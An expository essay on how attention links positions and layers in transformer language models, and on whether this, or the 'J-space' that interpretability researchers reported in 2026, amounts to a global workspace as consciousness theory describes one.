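Q, K and V are tables with one row for each position's query, key or value. QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, which is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. Each query or key has d numbers. If these vary independently with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the dot product has a variance of d, so with d = 64 its typical size is 8. Dividing by √64 reduces that to 1. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that, without this step, large dot products would make the head learn very slowly.

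Softmax turns the scores s into positive weights that add up to 1:

weight of position j = e^(s_j) / Σ e^(s_k).

Suppose a head at the last word of "They all rose" gives the three words scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the words' values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the head's output is the weighted sum of all three values, about (0.76, 0.33). Vaswani and colleagues note that such averaging loses detail. They use several heads partly to compensate, since each can concentrate on different positions.

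### Which positions can read which

A model that generates text predicts each token from the ones before it, so during training it must not use later tokens. Vaswani and colleagues enforce this with causal masking, which sets the attention score of every later position to minus infinity. Since e^(−∞) is 0, those positions get no weight.

Under a causal mask, the first position can attend only to itself, the second can attend to itself and the first, and so on. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore has 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 permitted pairs for each head in each layer. If we exclude each position's link to itself, 499,500 of the 999,000 possible one-way links are permitted, a graph density of 50%.

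*Hyperbolic Attention Networks* (2018) describes attention as "all-to-all message passing", which is true only of models that read in both directions. The original transformer's encoder, which read the sentence to be translated, worked this way, and with 1,000 tokens it would connect all 1,000,000 pairs. In a text-generating model, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, which leaves out almost half the pairs, and adding layers does not change this. The vector at "bank" is the same whether the text continues with "of the river" or "of England", so any correction has to happen at later positions.

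### Positions and processors

Dense attention links token positions widely, but that does not necessarily mean it links the kind of specialised processors that workspace theory is about. Token positions are not specialised. The same layers, with the same learned matrices, process every position, and position 7 may hold a verb in one text and a comma in the next.

Heads and feed-forward blocks are better candidates for processors. Vaswani and colleagues found that different heads learn different tasks, many of which seem related to the structure of the sentence. These components communicate through the residual stream, the running vector at each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from it through one set of learned matrices and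 adds its result through another. What a layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. Multiplying one layer's output matrix by a later layer's input matrix gives what Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights, which measure how much the later layer picks up from the earlier one.

In a 36-layer model, 630 of the 1,260 possible one-way links between layers (again 50%) exist in this sense. Within a single pass, layer 3 can influence layer 30 but not the reverse. The pass therefore has nothing like the feedback that helps sustain ignition in workspace simulations.

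The stream also has limited capacity. Elhage and colleagues calculate that, halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. This limits the total amount of information in the stream but does not restrict it to one content at a time, because heads can write to separate parts of the vector without interfering with one another.

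Generating text adds a loop. After each pass, the model chooses one token and appends it to the text, and the next pass starts with that token at the first layer. In a standard transformer, the last layer's results can affect the first layer only through this choice of token. The vocabulary of gpt-oss has 201,088 tokens, so each choice carries at most log₂ 201,088 ≈ 17.6 bits, and 1,000 tokens of reasoning can feed back up to about 17,600 bits.

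The new position can also read the keys and values stored for earlier positions, but each layer reads only those from the same layer. Layer 1, for example, cannot read what earlier positions stored at layer 20. The chosen token is therefore the only route from late layers back to early ones. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) describes a model that widens this route by combining its final vector of 1,536 numbers with the next token before starting the next pass.

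### Attention and cortical wiring

| | Cortex | Dense attention in a text-generating model |
|---|---|---|
| What the links join | Areas or neurons | Token positions |
| Direction | Up and down the hierarchy | From earlier positions to later ones |
| Graph density | 66% among 29 macaque areas, far lower among neurons | 50% among positions |
| Effect of distance | Projections become rarer with distance | A distant link costs the same as a near one |
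| Core | 17 densely linked areas in the macaque | None among the permitted links |

The common contrast between the brain's fixed wiring and attention weights, which a model computes afresh for each text, compares two different things. An axon corresponds better to a permitted pair, which stays the same from text to text. An attention weight is more like the momentary effect of an axon's signal, which also changes. In the 1998 simulation, for example, the workspace amplified one input and suppressed another without changing any connection. The learned matrices of a finished model are fixed too. *One Token, Many Lessons* (2026) compares weights with weights when it contrasts attention with convolution, an older method that combines nearby tokens with fixed weights.

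The links are also narrower than the vectors they join. In gpt-oss, each layer's 64 heads share eight sets of keys and values, and each value has 64 numbers. In each layer, a position therefore makes 8 × 64 = 512 numbers available to the positions that attend to it, compared with the 2,880 in its residual stream. It sends a compressed version of its state, as a cortical area does through a few thousand outgoing axons.

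The cortex and the model differ more in the resources their connections require. Long axons take up space and use energy, so the cortex has few of them. An attention head does the same computation for neighbouring tokens as for tokens 900 positions apart, but the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the text's length. Doubling a text from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens raises the number of permitted pairs from 500,500 to 2,001,000.

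The links that dense attention permits have no core. In a text of 1,000 tokens, every position is linked to the 999 others, although the first only sends to them and the last only reads from them. Because these links are direct, no position lies on the shortest route between two others, so every position has a betweenness of 0.

A trained model's attention weights are much less even. Many heads put a large share of their weight on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. According to *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026), the first token received 47% of the attention in one model, and adding gates that can turn down a head's output reduced this to less than 5%. Many positions read from the first token, but it can read only itself, so it cannot act as a hub that collects content from one position and passes it to another.

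*Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) gives two explanations for these sinks. They may prevent the vectors from becoming too mixed as they pass through many layers. Softmax also forces a head to distribute a total weight of 1 even when no position is relevant, and the first token is a convenient place to put it. In gpt-oss, OpenAI added a learned term to the softmax, which lets a head attend to nothing.

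The residual stream is a better candidate for a hub, since every head and feed-forward block at a position reads from it and adds to it. If the stream counts as a node, the components at that position form a star around it. But a text of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 such streams. Whether a transformer has hubs therefore depends on whether the nodes are positions, components or streams, and the network reading does not specify which.

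### Many separate competitions

Softmax weights sum to 1, so raising one position's score lowers the weights of the others. In the example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, raising the second score to 2 gives weights of 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. The first position loses weight although its own score has not changed. *Hyperbolic Attention Networks* also tests sigmoid weights, each of which depends only on its own position's score. For the original scores, they would be 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50.

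However, each competition concerns only one query in one head. gpt-oss-120b has 2,304 heads (64 in each of 36 layers), so a text of 1,000 tokens involves about 2.3 million competitions. At the word "rose", one head may give most of its weight to "They" while another gives most of its weight to "all". Both heads add their results to the residual stream, and neither inhibits the other.

A global workspace needs a competition with one winner for the whole system. Softmax in an attention head does not provide this, and it does not even exclude the losers from the head's own output, since the position with a score of 0 still contributed 9%. Later layers could learn to favour one content and suppress the rest, but that would depend on training because the attention equation does not guarantee it.

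### Windowed, sparse and linear attention

Many models no longer use dense attention in every layer. In sliding-window attention, each position attends only to the most recent W positions, including itself. For a text of 131,072 tokens, the maximum for the dense layers of gpt-oss, a dense head has about 8.6 billion permitted pairs of positions. A head with a window of 128 has about 16.8 million, or 0.2% as many.

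GPT-3 already alternated dense layers with layers restricted to nearby tokens, as *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports. The gpt-oss models do the same with a window of 128 tokens. In Google's Gemma 4 31B, 50 of the 60 layers have a window of 1,024 tokens, according to *Graphical einops* (2026). Meta's Muse Glimmer repeats a block of three layers with a window of 2,048 tokens followed by one dense layer, according to DeLise and Cromelin's *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026).

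Sparse attention selects which tokens to read by relevance instead of distance. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a small component called an indexer scores all the preceding tokens, and the main attention reads only those with the highest scores. According to *IndexCache* (2026), the main attention reads 2,048 of them, but the indexer still has to compare every token with all the earlier ones. *LiteTopK* (2026) calls such methods indispensable now that texts of a million tokens are increasingly common.

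DeepSeek (2026) then combined selection with compression in DeepSeek-V4. Some layers merge every four tokens into one entry and read the 512 or 1,024 most relevant entries, depending on the model. Others merge every 128 tokens and read all the resulting entries, about 7,800 for a million-token text. Both kinds also read the last 128 tokens uncompressed. At a million tokens, the larger V4 model uses 27% of V3.2's computation per token and 10% of its memory for stored keys and values.

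In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek (2026) made the layers share more of this work. Groups of four or six layers can use the same selection of 512 entries. For distant text, all the layers in the upper half of the model read one shared set of entries, which the model computes from the output of layer 20. This brings the design closer to a common selection and bottleneck, but the selection is still made separately for each position, and 512 entries are far more than a single content.

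Linear attention keeps no separate record of each earlier token. In its basic form, each head maintains a table of numbers S, which it updates and reads at every position t:

S_t = S_(t−1) + k_t v_tᵀ, output = S_tᵀ q_t,

where k, v and q are the key, value and query. The table never grows, so the cost per token stays constant. Gated versions also shrink the old table before each update. If the factor were always 0.99, a token's contribution would fall to 0.7% after 500 steps, though models can learn to vary the factor.

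Hybrid models combine different kinds of layers. The model in *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) has 15 gated linear-attention layers, five windowed layers and no dense ones. Each linear layer has to represent all the preceding text in 16 tables of 128 × 128 numbers (262,144 in total), even when that text is about a million bytes long.

| Model | Layers | What a position reads directly |
|---|---|---|
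| gpt-oss-120b | 36 | The last 128 positions in half the layers, all earlier positions in the other half |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60 | The last 1,024 positions in 50 layers |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 40 | The last 128 positions in every layer, plus 512 selected entries in 38 of them |
| *Learning to Learn a Language* | 20 | A running table in 15 layers, a window in five |

### Indirect reach

Windowed layers can pass information along in steps. A window of 128 positions, counting the reader's own, extends 127 positions back. The next layer reads vectors that already contain information from their own windows, so its reach extends another 127 positions. DeLise and Cromelin give the general rule for L layers:

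maximum distance = L × (W − 1).

After ten layers, information can travel 10 × 127 = 1,270 positions. *LT2* (2026) proves the same result for a model that applies one windowed layer repeatedly. In a text of 1,000 tokens, eight layers are enough for the first token to influence the last.

Replacing the direct links of dense attention with the indirect links of stacked windows makes no difference on the cell reading, since neither version has pyramidal neurons. It makes no difference on the network reading either, because dense attention has no core and stacked windows do not create one. They resemble the clock-face network, which also lacks a core.

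The designs that pass distant content through a shared state are more interesting for the network reading. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash this state is the output of layer 20, and in linear attention it is the running table. Engineers introduced both bottlenecks to save memory and computation. This fits the explanation that brains have hubs because hubs save wiring, although a single bottleneck does not amount to a connective core.

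On the reach reading, an indirect route is as good as a direct one if the content arrives soon enough and strongly enough. Timing matters because each step takes one layer. If content needs eight windowed layers to cross a text, the processors in the first seven layers cannot use it at the far end during that pass. In gpt-oss, which alternates windowed and dense layers, content from any earlier position can arrive within two layers.

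A bigger problem is how weak the influence of distant positions can be. The position 1,270 places back has only one route through ten windowed layers, because every step has to cover the full 127 positions. If each head spread its weight evenly over its 128-position window, that route would contribute (1/128)¹⁰, less than one part in 10²⁰. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* argues that such dilution and the residual stream's tendency to preserve what is already at a position limit the effective reach to roughly one window, however many layers there are.

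Results from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash support this. To reconstruct the windowed keys and values for the upper 20 layers exactly, the model would have to reprocess the last 20 × 128 = 2,560 tokens. DeepSeek reprocesses only 128 and finds a negligible effect on answer quality. But almost every layer also reads selected entries from the whole text, so distant content can reach it without passing through a chain of windows. The result shows that this model hardly depends on long chains of windows, but it doesn't rule out that such chains can work.

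Trained heads can concentrate their weight on particular positions. If a head at each of ten steps gave 90% of its weight to the right position, 35% of the signal (0.9¹⁰) would remain. DeLise and Cromelin tested whether models relay information in practice by limiting five models to the keys and values of the most recent 512 tokens. Each text contained a secret code, which the model later had to choose from four options, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. When the code's own keys and values had just become unavailable and the model could use only traces of it at later positions, accuracy was 100% for Muse Glimmer, 97% for Mistral 7B, 82% for Llama 3.1 8B, and 47% and 32% for two Qwen models.

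The two best models are also the two with windowed attention in their published designs, so training with windows may teach a model to relay information, but they differ from the others in many other ways. The code had also only just left the window in this test. A second test used a longer phrase to introduce the code, which put it up to eight positions further back. Muse Glimmer still scored 96% and Mistral 89%, while Llama fell to 56%. These results show that a model can use content it can no longer read directly, but not that it could do so over the full distance the formula allows.

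On the reach reading, sparse attention can leave most tokens unread and still have wide reach, because a workspace needs a route for any content that might be selected but doesn't need to use every route constantly. An unselected token has no direct link to the reader in that layer, but the indexer scored it and could have selected it for a different query. Reach suffers only if the indexer repeatedly fails to select a token that a later processor needs.

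## Whether attention's reach gives a language model a workspace

Attention lets a token position in a language model read any earlier position, but researchers trying to build a workspace into a neural network usually add a narrower channel. A workspace has to select one content for the whole system, whereas dense attention makes a separate selection for every position and head.

### Designs with a shared bottleneck

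*Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021) replaces all-pairs attention with a small shared memory. The modules, which can be the token positions of a transformer, compete for a few memory slots, and only those with the highest attention scores write to them. Every module then reads the slots. Among 100 modules, all-pairs attention has 9,900 one-way links, while eight slots need 1,600 (800 for writing and 800 for reading). The slots are hubs, like the three hubs in the 12-node network.

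Networks with the shared memory did better than standard transformers on tasks such as judging whether three clusters of dots form an equilateral triangle. This suggests that a bottleneck can help modules coordinate. But these tests measured accuracy, so they do not show that a network without a bottleneck lacks a workspace.

VanRullen and Kanai (2021), in *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory*, start from separate networks that have already learned different skills, such as vision and language. Each network represents information in its own format, so one network needs a translation as well as a connection to use another's content. They propose a shared space with translators into and out of each format, trained so that content is preserved when translated into another format and back. Attention determines which network's content enters the shared space.

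The Perceiver, a network from DeepMind, uses a small array of vectors to read from a much larger input. For an image of 50,176 pixels, an array of 512 vectors requires about 26 million comparisons, while all-pairs attention would require 2.5 billion. *The Perceiver Architecture is a Functional Global Workspace* (Juliani, Kanai and Sasai, 2022) argues that the array works as a workspace because its small size forces it to select from the input and its current content influences what it reads next.

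In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) turned the theory into four conditions: specialised modules that work in parallel, a workspace with limited capacity, broadcast to all the modules, and selection that depends on what the workspace already contains. They doubted that the Perceiver broadcasts, because its latent array does not send content back to the modules that supply the input. They also doubted that standard transformers qualify, because each layer can influence only later ones and the residual stream is not an obvious bottleneck, being as wide as the vectors that the layers read from it. Elhage and colleagues found the stream narrow when they compared it with all the neurons that write to it, so whether it counts as a bottleneck depends on what it is compared with.

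In *A Case for AI Consciousness*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024) argue that language agents already come close to having a workspace and would need only modest changes to have one. Language agents are programs that combine a language model with modules for perception, memory and planning. What one module writes becomes part of the prompt for another. The surrounding program passes this text between modules, so the argument would apply equally to agents whose language model lacks dense attention.

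| Design | What the links join | Source of the capacity limit | Route back to the senders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared memory (Goyal and colleagues) | Modules or token positions | A few memory slots | Every module reads the slots |
| Shared space (VanRullen and Kanai) | Separately trained networks | Attention at the entrance | Translation into each format |
| Perceiver | A large input and a small array | The size of the array | None to the input modules |
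| Language agent | Modules that exchange text | Depends on the program | The program can send text to any module |
| Standard transformer | Token positions and layers | Disputed | Only through generated text |

### A workspace that emerged in training

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for a workspace in models that nobody had designed to have one. They mainly studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Since people can usually report what they are conscious of, the researchers searched for internal states that the model is ready to put into words.

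Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects what the model is likely to say, immediately or later. For layer ℓ it computes

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t,

where h_ℓ,t is the vector at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final vector at the same or a later position. The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts. Combining J_ℓ with the matrix that scores possible next tokens gives one direction in the residual stream for each token in the vocabulary. Activity along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" at some point.

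Only a few of these directions are strongly active at once. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the states that can be built from a small number of them, usually up to 25. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in a layer's activity. It behaves like a workspace from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model's layers.

In one test, the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The "spider" direction became active in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped this direction for the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, swaps like this produced the answer that fit the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

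To check that the J-space was special, the researchers used another method to find the model's representation of the intermediate concept, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder, which contained most of the representation, changed it in only 28%, and in 6% when they also held the relevant J-space activity at its normal level.

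To test whether different processes could use the same content, Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the answers changed to match. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked 76 times, and 101 times when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, so the results are good evidence that content can be used flexibly, but not that it reaches every processor.

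The J-space also seems to separate deliberate from automatic processing. When "Spanish" was exchanged for "French" in the J-space, the model reported that a Spanish passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. Yet it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

### What removing the J-space and its carriers did

Gurnee and colleagues next suppressed the ten most active J-space directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. When they did this over a wide band of layers, accuracy on two-step reasoning fell almost to zero. Performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a text was nearly unaffected. Performance on arithmetic problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

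Another experiment bears more directly on attention's reach. The researchers measured how strongly and faithfully each attention head copies J-space directions from one position to another. They called the top 1% of heads in the workspace layers "broadcast heads" and switched them off. For comparison, they switched off the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

| Measure | Intact model | Without broadcast heads | Without random heads |
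|---|---|---|---|
| Top 25 J-space words that stay in the top 25, in the most affected layers | 100% | 67% | 86% |
| Next-token predictions that change | 0% | 5% | 2% |
| Trials in which the model reports an implanted concept | 54% | 9% | Slightly above 54% |

In the last of these tests, the researchers added a concept to the model's activity while it read the user's message, then asked whether it noticed an implanted thought. To be reported, the concept had to travel from the message to the later position where the model answered. When the researchers switched off the broadcast heads, the model could rarely report the concept, even though the other 99% of heads in those layers could still read earlier positions.

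This is the best evidence so far that attention's reach is not enough for a workspace. An untrained transformer with the same design permits the same links as a trained one. Training adds a common format for certain contents and a few heads that carry it. Later feed-forward blocks also amplify J-space directions up to about ten times as much as random ones, but do not amplify the output directions of typical neurons.

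The broadcast heads somewhat resemble hubs, since a small set of them carries much of the traffic. But Gurnee and colleagues did not test whether these heads are densely linked to one another or whether most routes between other components pass through them. The results therefore support a learned broadcasting system but do not establish a connective core.

### How far the J-space resembles a global workspace

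The Jacobian lens selects directions for their influence on the model's output, so their wide influence inside the model may be partly a result of the method. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long raise this problem in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection that Anthropic invited. They still consider the main finding significant, because the method did not guarantee that the directions would have all these effects. The Spanish passage supports their view, since a direction chosen for its influence on words changed the model's reasoning about the language but not the language it wrote in.

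Butlin, Shiller and colleagues distinguish three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that a model has some representations that it can report and reason with. The second is that those representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and what effects it has. The strongest is that the stream also connects specialised modules, as global workspace theory describes. They find strong evidence for the first claim and suggestive evidence for the second. The broadcast heads could be such a shared mechanism, but their scores are averages, so different heads might each carry only part of the J-space. In the same collection, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports replicating some of the findings on a model with public weights.

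In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) call the result a landmark in consciousness research and conclude that the J-space meets their criterion of global availability. The J-space has no dedicated units, since the same units also carry content outside it. Dehaene and Naccache think the brain's physical constraints probably favoured large pyramidal neurons with long axons, but they call such details "largely irrelevant" to whether machines can achieve conscious processing. Because Dehaene co-proposed the 1998 model, this is strong evidence that the theory does not require a particular type of cell.

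Attention's reach does not settle whether experience requires living cells, which Butlin, Shiller and colleagues leave open. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical model that combines evidence about a system with assumptions about which level of its organisation matters for consciousness. Its illustrative results for current language models ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8. The researchers intended this range to show how much the results depend on the assumptions, not to estimate the probability that a language model is conscious.

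### Ignition in layers

Gurnee and colleagues also tested for ignition, the sudden entry of a content into the workspace, by blending the input vectors of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". They varied the blend from one name to the other, using 16 pairs of names and 40 sentences. In early layers, activity changed gradually with the blend. From about layer 38, it stayed close to the pattern for one country and then switched sharply to the other. This measurement did not use the Jacobian lens, so the lens did not create the boundary near layer 38. Dehaene and Naccache had asked for this kind of experiment, but they still don't consider ignition fully demonstrated.

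Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, compared how sharply information appears across the layers of 12 models. Nine are ordinary transformers and two are versions of Mamba, which has a running state instead of attention. The remaining model, Huginn, applies the same transformer block repeatedly. At each layer, Rahbar trained a probe, a simple classifier, to read a property such as grammatical correctness from the model's activity. An S-shaped curve then described how the probe's accuracy rose with depth:

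accuracy = a + (b − a) / (1 + e^(−β(ℓ − ℓ₀))),

where a and b are the lowest and highest accuracy, ℓ is the layer and ℓ₀ is the midpoint. The steepness β is the Ignition Index. It averaged 130.0 for the ordinary transformers and 68.7 for Mamba. In a control with 11 of the models, shuffling the correct answers reduced the average from 113.1 to 11.8, so the index responds to real structure in the language.

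Rahbar attributes the difference to attention's ability to broadcast, but the evidence is weak. The smaller Mamba model scored 111, above GPT-2 Small (105) and Pythia 70M (60), which both use attention. Averaging the models' published scores, instead of all the curve fits, gives 149 for the transformers and 95 for Mamba, a smaller ratio. About 23% of the fits hit the maximum allowed value of 300, although excluding them widened the relative gap.

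The index may also be more precise than the data allow. By Rahbar's formula, accuracy climbs from 10% to 90% of its range within 4.39/β layers, which is 0.03 layers for a score of 130 and 0.06 for a score of 68.7. The probes measure only whole layers, so they cannot distinguish such steep curves. Rahbar's plots show depth as a fraction of the network, but even on that scale, a score of 130 means the climb takes less than one layer in a 24-layer model.

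The comparison with Mamba does not isolate reach either, because Mamba's running state can also carry content from early tokens to late ones. It compares direct with indirect routes, in models that also differ in other ways. Training also affects the index. In Pythia 410M, the average index rose from 40 to 66 at training step 256, while the permitted links stayed the same. The larger Pythia 1.4B stayed near zero from step 4,000 onwards in the training analysis but scored 176 in the main one. The training analysis used only 200 sentences per task, so the index may be sensitive to the amount of data.

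Three of Rahbar's four advance predictions failed, including those that larger models and clearer inputs would produce sharper transitions. Rahbar left it to later work to remove the information at the transition and see what depends on it.

### Pictures, words and the middle layers

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, extended the Jacobian lens to models that answer questions about pictures. In these models, a vision encoder processes patches of the image, and a language decoder combines the encoder's output with the question. This division is closer to Baars's separate processors than anything in a text-only model. Huang and Wang built a lens for each part and expressed both readings in the same vocabulary, so they could check, for example, whether "bicycle" was readable from an image patch before the decoder had processed the question.

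The researchers found that the question influenced which concepts were accessible in the decoder, and that swapping concepts could redirect answers that took several steps of reasoning. The pattern appeared in several families of models with different internal organisation. In a model the researchers trained themselves, concepts became readable early in training, but reliable selection according to the question developed later, which suggests that the model learned to make visual content available before it learned to choose among it.

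Gurnee and colleagues report that Urbina-Rodríguez and colleagues applied integrated information decomposition, the method Luppi and colleagues used in their brain study, to language models. They found a synergistic core in the middle layers and more redundancy in the early and late ones. If every layer permits the same links between positions, reach cannot explain this difference, which must come from what the layers have learned or from their position in the network.

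Researchers could test reach directly by training two models that differ only in their attention, such as one with dense attention and one with stacked windows. They could then compare how well a J-space content influences distant positions in each model, and whether switching off the broadcast heads has the same effect in both. None of these 2026 experiments included that comparison.

### Limited capacity

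Dense attention makes a strict capacity limit harder to achieve, because a language model can retrieve what it stored at any earlier position, whereas a person has to keep information active or risk losing it. Each position also has its own J-space.

Capacity at a single position does seem limited. About 25 J-space directions are typically active in a workspace layer, but many concern the same topic. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words it had already read were present at once across all the workspace layers, and one or two in any single layer. When the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list was present after a few items, including words the model had not yet read. When the category changed, the old words disappeared within a few items.

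Dehaene and Naccache interpret this as a single state of mind with many aspects, which would bring the model closer to the human limit. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues caution that the lens detects only concepts with a single-token name. The model could also think about two concepts at once, but it had trouble with multi-step arithmetic while holding another concept in mind. This suggests competition that depends on task difficulty, and is weaker evidence for a bottleneck that admits one content at a time.

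The objection is mostly about selection, since stronger inhibition between contents could lower a model's capacity without changing which positions it can read.

### Receivers of the broadcast

A broadcast needs receivers that do different things with the content. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge having no evidence of clearly separate modules outside the J-space. The model can use "France" to find a capital, a language or a continent, but one general system for recalling facts might do all three. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues add that it is unclear what delivery to all modules would mean in a system that is not made of modules.

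They also point out that the traditional picture of separate modules may oversimplify even the brain, so a language model need not match it exactly. But the model does need a variety of processes that can use the same content. The results on reporting, planning rhymes, reasoning and recalling facts make such variety plausible. To establish it, researchers would have to identify several independent circuits, then show that the same J-space content changes what each of them does.

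This objection concerns what the links connect. Denser attention would not help if all the receivers did the same thing, and a model with distinct receivers could manage with fewer links. The vision encoder is a clearer case of a separate processor, but in the models Huang and Wang describe, information runs only from the encoder to the decoder, so the encoder supplies content without receiving the broadcast. Dehaene and Naccache's earlier account requires connections in both directions, so it would exclude the encoder from the workspace.

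### The missing return path

Within a single pass, even the J-space has limited reach. It begins to work like a workspace at about layer 38. Components in roughly the first third of the model can therefore contribute to it, but they cannot receive its content until the next pass, through the chosen token. Unlike the other two objections, this one concerns the wiring, and it applies to the reach reading itself.

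Gurnee and colleagues reply that a feedforward network can imitate a recurrent one for as many steps as it has layers. The model can repeat an early layer's work in a later layer instead of sending content back. This reply is partly convincing, because if layers 20 and 60 both contain a circuit for the same function, the two circuits could count as one processor, which content from layer 50 can reach at layer 60. But the model would have to learn both copies, and the J-space experiments do not show that it does so for every contributing processor.

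Generated text provides a longer loop. Dehaene and Naccache accept that it links the current content of the J-space to past and future output, but they regard the lack of self-sustaining activity as a key difference from the brain. They also report a preliminary experiment by Jack Lindsey, one of the J-space researchers, in which the first word of a sequence determined the last. Suppressing the J-space impaired the model's prediction of the last word when other words separated it from the first, but not when the two were adjacent. The J-space may therefore help the model connect separated words, even though attention can read the first word directly.

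Engineers can also add a return path while keeping attention. Huginn feeds the output of its repeated block back into the same block, by default 32 times for each token. Rahbar's index was 235 across these repetitions and 111 across the model's depth. The index is too uncertain for this to be good evidence of ignition, but Huginn's design shows that the lack of a return path is a feature of standard transformers, not of attention.
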